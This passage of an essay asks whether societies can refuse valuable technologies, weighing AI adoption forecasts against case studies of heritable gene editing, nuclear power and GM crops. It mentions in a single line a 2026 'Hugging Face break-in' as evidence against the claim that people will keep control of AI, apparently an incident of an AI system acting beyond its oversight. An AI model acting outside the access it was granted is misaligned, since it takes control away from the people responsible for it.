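Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University doubt that competition works as quickly as determinists suppose. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of products, and adoption, which is limited by how fast people and organisations can change. Factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, and slowest where errors are dangerous.

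Adopters would take much longer to catch up if adoption were slow. If their growth advantage builds up evenly over 40 years instead of arriving at once, an eventual gap of 20 percentage points lets them catch up in about 30 years rather than 11. With a gap of 3 points, it takes about 93 years rather than 73. Refusal still fails in the end if nothing else changes, but a generation is long enough to write and test rules.

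Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control. They think more and more jobs will consist of instructing and supervising AI. They also think companies will have commercial reasons to keep AI supervised, because a system that nobody can control makes too many costly mistakes. The robotaxi business offers some support for this, since one collision ended Cruise's service while Waymo kept growing.

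In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project disputed this account of slow adoption. They replied that doctors, lawyers and programmers had taken up AI on their own initiative. Both sides may be describing something real. The reported fast adoption is mostly of AI as an assistant, while slow adoption is most plausible where AI would act alone. A doctor can consult a chatbot immediately, but a hospital that wants software to prescribe drugs alone has to deal with insurers, regulators and its own lawyers.

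In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they all accepted that very strong general AI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. Although the two camps disagree deeply about the speed of AI, both appear to agree with the public about delegation, and think that AI systems shouldn't make important decisions or control critical infrastructure.

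Both camps can cite events from 2026. By the summer, most American adults had used AI tools, but robotaxis were still rare, so use had spread much faster than machines that act without a driver or a reviewer. The Hugging Face break-in counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control. But OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which is roughly what they would predict a company would do with an unreliable product. OpenAI's decision doesn't show whether a company would do the same if a competitor were months ahead.

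Expert opinion can't settle the question either. For *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technology experts whether, by 2035, designers would let people easily control most decisions made with the help of technology. Of the 540 who answered, 56% said no and 44% said yes. The experts weren't a random sample, and they replied in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The near-even split shows that informed opinion was divided then, but it is very weak evidence about 2035.

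Predictions of inevitability can also affect what happens. Dotson (2015) writes that scholars have long recognised determinism's antidemocratic slant, and looks at how people come to see some technologies as unavoidable. Anyone persuaded that refusal is pointless has less reason to attend a council hearing or turn down a job. Drago notes that Mechanize is recruiting, and asks why it would need to if nothing could stop full automation. A company can consider an outcome certain and still recruit because it wants to get there first. But Drago points out that few people can advance the most capable AI, so if enough of them declined such jobs, automation would at least arrive later.

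## Technologies that societies have held back

If competition always overrode refusal, there should be very few valuable technologies that people could have used but didn't. AI Impacts, which Katja Grace founded, has looked for them through its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not have affected them directly. General Motors' retreat from robotaxis probably wouldn't count, since the company was protecting its own money.

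### Three cases and eleven guesses

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated: nuclear power, which some countries reject; geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, for instance by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere; and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers on purpose to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. It also lists eleven plausible cases that the group has not investigated, including airships, fracking, genetically modified crops and the genetic engineering of humans.

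*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) puts the benefit of geoengineering at $1–10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1–10 billion. But Korzekwa thinks the biggest reason to doubt these cases is that it isn't clear who could have captured the value. A cooler planet benefits everyone, including countries that paid nothing towards it. Challenge trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but Pfizer might have earned little extra. Korzekwa is also unsurprised that nobody has deployed geoengineering yet, because it would work within months or years and the costs of global warming are not yet very high.

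The group's way of finding cases is another weakness. Its researchers brainstorm, ask other people and pick promising candidates, which can show that societies sometimes hold technologies back, but not how often. The list would look the same whether societies had resisted three tempting technologies out of six or three out of 600. The researcher Matthijs Maas has compiled a longer list and rated how strong each restraint was, but he calls the ratings subjective, and his list also includes only cases of restraint. A fairer test would start with every technology that had determined opponents in, say, 1970 and count how many are in use today. It would have to include in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which many churches and some scientists condemned and which now accounts for 2.6% of American births.

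The case of nuclear power in Italy is enough to refute the claim that people *always* end up using a valuable technology. It is harder to say whether such exceptions resemble AI or augmentation.

### Gene-edited babies

Heritable gene editing is the held-back technology closest to human augmentation. It means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child carries the change and can pass it on. Doctors already edit some patients' genes, for example to treat sickle cell disease, but in cells that play no part in reproduction.

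In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. He had altered their CCR5 gene to protect them from HIV, which their father had. According to PBS's *Most Americans support gene editing to protect babies, poll finds*, many American scientists objected that there were already effective ways to prevent infection. The experiment was meant to give healthy children a resistance that few people have, so it was arguably closer to augmentation than to therapy.

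*Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) reports that a court convicted He Jiankui in December 2019 of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. The court relied on an article of the criminal code about unlicensed medical activity, which doesn't mention embryos. China has since changed its criminal law to prohibit implanting edited embryos.

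Nearly every country with a policy on heritable genome editing forbids it. In 2020 four researchers examined the rules in 106 countries. One of them reports in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* that 75 countries prohibited the practice, five of them with possible exceptions, and none permitted it. The center is a watchdog that opposes heritable editing, but the team published the legal texts behind its count. Of the other 31 countries, 28 had no relevant policy and three had rules that the team couldn't classify. The survey left out roughly 90 more countries. A clinic that wanted to avoid a ban would look among these countries. R. Alta Charo, a specialist in bioethics law, fears "genome-editing tourism", according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy*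 (2026).

The American ban depends on a clause in Congress's yearly spending bills. The clause forbids the FDA even to consider experiments that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and it lapses if Congress fails to renew it.

Public refusal doesn't explain these laws very well, at least in the United States. In the 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 48% would want gene editing to reduce their baby's risk of serious disease and 50% would not. Although 68% were worried about the technology, 36% expected it to do society more good than harm and 28% expected more harm than good. A larger share, 66%, would not want a brain chip for themselves, yet Congress has passed no similar ban on brain chips.

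Public opinion has hardly changed since. The Center for Genetics and Society's *What Does “the Public” Think About Heritable Genome Editing?* cites a later poll in which 30% thought such editing would be a good idea for society, 30% thought it would be a bad idea and 39% weren't sure. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *HGE Topline Report* (2026) describes an October 2025 survey that again found people ambivalent.

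Public support for editing babies' genes depends on the purpose. Funk and Hefferon (2018) report in *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies Depend on How It Would* that 72% of Americans accepted editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would have at birth, while a majority thought editing for intelligence took technology too far. People are also less keen on the research than on its results. In a poll covered by PBS and taken after He Jiankui's announcement, 48% opposed government funding for tests on human embryos and 26% favoured it.

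### Who is holding gene editing back

Scientists have been more united than the public. In May 2025 three organisations representing researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) quotes Bruce Levine, a former president of one of them, who said that researchers lack the tools to make it safe "now and for at least the next 10 ...". The organisations also saw no compelling medical need, because doctors can treat many of the same diseases by editing a patient's other cells. They wanted stronger bans, no funding or academic rewards for scientists who went ahead anyway, and limits on access to equipment. They have interests of their own, because many of their members develop the treatments they recommended instead,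 and a damaged baby could ruin the whole field's reputation. The safety problem is still real, since an edit may, for example, reach only some of an embryo's cells or make unintended changes.

The organisations repeated their position that November in response to what ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) calls commercial efforts to normalise the practice. Smith and Hunt's *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (August 2026) still argued for restraint for at least the next ten years, which made the earliest end date more than a year later than before.

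Over time, though, scientists' objections have softened. In 2015, the committee of an international summit opposed any use of heritable editing until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was a consensus in favour. Three years later, just after He Jiankui's announcement, the next summit's committee thought it was time to define a route towards clinical trials. In 2021, Zou and colleagues write, the main society for stem cell research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". Much of this resistance is about how well the tools work and could fade as they improve.

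Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three American startups that were considering embryo editing in 2025: Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics. Preventive raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026). Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. Origin tests its tools on stem cells from donated embryos, and Tie hopes the data will persuade Congress to lift the ban. She told NPR that she only wants to help people have healthy children, but Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks such companies really aim to improve babies.

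For most couples at risk, editing would add little to what a fertility clinic can already do. If one parent carries a mutation that affects half of their embryos on average, the clinic can test the embryos and implant a healthy one. With four embryos, the chance that all are affected is (½)⁴, or one in 16. Nicole and Asaf Ezra, who invested in Origin and donated three affected embryos to it, have been unlucky. Their treatment eventually produced one healthy embryo, but the pregnancy ended in miscarriage.

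The restraint on heritable editing therefore comes mainly from scientists' caution, which governments have turned into law. Scientists are cautious mainly because the technique is immature, but that can't be the whole explanation. He Jiankui produced gene-edited babies with the tools of 2018, and no other team is publicly known to have done so since. The threat of prison and professional disgrace has presumably deterred others. But the startups appeared once the tools had improved, so the restraint may weaken just as keeping it begins to mean giving something up.

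It is also weak evidence of whether people would resist augmentation. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic differences with tiny effects, and nobody can yet edit that many safely, so people haven't had the chance to refuse such editing. NPR reports that companies already screen embryos for IQ and height. Screening only lets a couple choose among the embryos they already have, but it has the same aim, and American law allows it.

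### Nuclear power on two sides of a border

Nuclear power is better evidence because it works and similar countries made opposite choices about it. The figures come from AI Impacts' study of the case, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023).

| Country | Nuclear share of electricity | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| France | About 70% | Large protests had little effect |
| United States | About 20% | Builders started almost no reactors after 1978 |
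| Germany | About 20% in 2010, none since April 2023 | The government closed the reactors after the Fukushima accident |
| Italy | None since 1990 | Voters rejected nuclear power in 1987 and 2011 |

Accidents alone don't explain these differences, since the French also knew about Fukushima. Opponents in some countries had better opportunities to influence nuclear policy. The French government announced its nuclear programme after the 1973 oil crisis without a public or parliamentary debate. Italians voted in referendums soon after Chernobyl and again soon after Fukushima, when 94% of voters rejected new reactors.

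In the United States the obstacle was cost. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those from the 1960s and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts blames safety rules that regulators kept tightening, sometimes while a plant was under construction, but isn't sure whether activists had planned this. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American price. If construction makes up 80% of the cost of nuclear electricity, and that electricity costs $150 per megawatt-hour in the United States, then Korean building costs would reduce it to

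150 × (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 4) = $60

AI Impacts estimates that nuclear power under better rules could cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal, and that replacing coal with it for a fifth of American electricity would save $16 billion a year. But it also finds that nuclear power would cost about the same as natural gas. American utilities replaced much of their coal with gas, and coal's share of electricity fell from 45% in 2010 to 20% in 2022. Cheap gas may explain the recent lack of new reactors better than protest does.

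Earlier opposition could still have contributed to nuclear power's high price. Builders normally learn to make a technology more cheaply as they make more of it. Korzekwa argues that opponents and regulators limited this learning by limiting construction, so nuclear power stayed expensive and attracted fewer orders.

Refusing nuclear power has caused deaths as well as financial losses. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's reactors added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs, did $1.8 billion of climate damage, and killed about 1,100 people a year through extra air pollution. The benefits, less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, were worth $0.2 billion. A pro-nuclear Italian government put the total cost of Italy's refusal at over €50 billion, or about €1.8 billion a year.

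Each country was giving up roughly a thousandth of its national income, which a rich country can afford indefinitely. Nobody in these cases gave up an advantage nearly as large as the one determinists expect from AI.

Italy's refusal has also been incomplete. About 5% of its electricity comes from nuclear plants across the border, according to The European's *Italy’s nuclear return marks a victory for reason over fear*, an opinion piece by a supporter of nuclear energy. Italy's government now wants reactors again. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and the World Bank ended its ban on funding nuclear energy in June of that year, according to Slashdot's *World Bank lifts ban on funding nuclear energy in boost to industry*. Taiwan, by contrast, closed its last reactor in May 2025. Even if Italy builds again, its refusal will have lasted more than a generation.

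### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have inserted, usually so that the plant survives weedkiller or kills insects that eat it. American farmers plant GM varieties on more than 90% of their maize, soya and cotton land. European Union farmers may grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize. In 2019 they planted about 110,000 hectares of it, around 1% of the EU's maize area, nearly all in Spain. Most member states have used a 2015 law to ban its cultivation.

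European opposition to GM crops grew in the late 1990s, soon after the "mad cow" scandal had destroyed much of the public's trust in food regulators. European farmers also had less to gain from the crops. They grow little soya, and the insect that GM maize kills is a serious pest only in some regions, including parts of Spain. Farmers elsewhere could keep buying ordinary seed. Europeans have kept GM crops out of their fields, but they still import tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year, mostly GM, to feed their animals.

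European farmers still grow hardly any GM crops, even though the United States, Canada and Argentina won a case at the World Trade Organization in 2006 over Europe's delays in approving GM products. Europe's resistance also affected GM crops elsewhere through trade. In 2004 the seed company Monsanto shelved a GM wheat after North American farmers worried about losing customers in Europe and Japan. No country approved another GM wheat for growing until 2020, when Argentina accepted a drought-tolerant variety. American regulators cleared the same wheat in 2024.

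Europe is now loosening its rules for some newer crops. England passed a law in 2023 that makes it easier to sell gene-edited plants if conventional breeding could have produced the same change, and EU negotiators provisionally agreed on similar rules in December 2025. Crops with genes from other species stay under the old rules. Scientists have in effect found a way to get some of the benefits without the method that people rejected.

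### When restraint lasts

These cases suggest five conditions that might help a restraint to last, though a few hand-picked examples can't prove any of them.

| Condition | Nuclear power | GM crops | Heritable editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can see the activity | Yes | Yes, by testing the plants | Hardly |
| Few producers | Yes | Few seed companies, many farmers | Few so far, but many clinics have the basic skills |
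| Close substitute | Coal and gas | Ordinary seed and imports | Embryo testing |
| Small military value | Yes for electricity, no for weapons | Yes | Yes, so far |
| Agreement across borders | No | No | Broad, with gaps |

In all three cases, the condition met most clearly is that the technology had a close substitute. International agreement seems less necessary than people often assume, since Italy gave up nuclear power while neighbouring France kept it. Agreement matters if the aim is to prevent a technology's use worldwide, but even for gene editing it is weak. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* describes the global rules as fragmented and largely voluntary. The World Health Organization recommended a review of its 2021 framework after three years, but nobody had published one by the end of 2025.

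AI as a whole has no close substitute if Barnett and his colleagues are right about how widely it could be used. But for some decisions, such as those in parole hearings, an official who takes the software's advice can be a close substitute for software that decides alone. This is not true of missile defence, where software that decides alone also has the most military value.

The best argument that AI will not be held back is probably its military value, because a government that suspects its rivals of cheating has a strong reason to cheat too. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons but kept developing them in secret. However, Washington and Moscow did cut their nuclear missiles, which inspectors could count. AI development is harder to check because, although large data centres are easy to see, Korzekwa points out that one training an AI may be hard to tell from one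 updating a search engine. The use of AI in decisions can also be hard to detect, since a person refused a loan by a bank's software may receive the same letter as someone refused by an employee.

Only a few companies can train the most capable models, so regulators could start with them. But anyone can copy a finished model, and some developers publish theirs for public download. Korzekwa also argues that if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, restraint as successful as that on nuclear power would still not be enough. With nuclear waste, by contrast, someone who worries about it probably thinks two power plants are about twice as bad as one, so halving the number helps.

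His main hope is that social norms will constrain AI. Pfizer would have lost its standing with doctors if it had infected volunteers against the rules, and he would like people to see unauthorised AI development the same way. He also notes that regulators are cautious because they get blamed when something they approved goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well. Both effects are weaker where no regulator has to approve a product before its release.

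Norms among scientists can also collapse quickly. Geoengineering was close to taboo among climate researchers until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, one of the most respected of them, published a paper on it. Within two years the number of such papers had risen more than twentyfold. AI would be harder to make taboo, because so many people have already built careers on it.

Brain implants for healthy people meet more of the conditions. A few companies make the devices, surgeons have to implant them, and in most rich countries a regulator must approve them first. A healthy person who wants to think or work faster has substitutes that need no surgery, including AI. The implants' military value is small at present, although the American military has paid for research on brain-computer interfaces for decades.

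The other side can point out that no international agreement covers augmentation. If a clinic in Dubai offered augmentation surgery, a Londoner could have it done there and return to work without her colleagues noticing.

Medical uses also make augmentation harder to hold back. Opposition to nuclear power made it less attractive, because building fewer reactors meant gaining less experience in building them. A ban on augmentation wouldn't have this effect on brain implants, because paralysed patients need them and companies will keep improving them for those patients. AI developers can similarly earn money from assistants and use it to build better models, even if nobody lets the software make a final decision. Augmentation and AI decision-making would therefore both become more tempting while people refused them.
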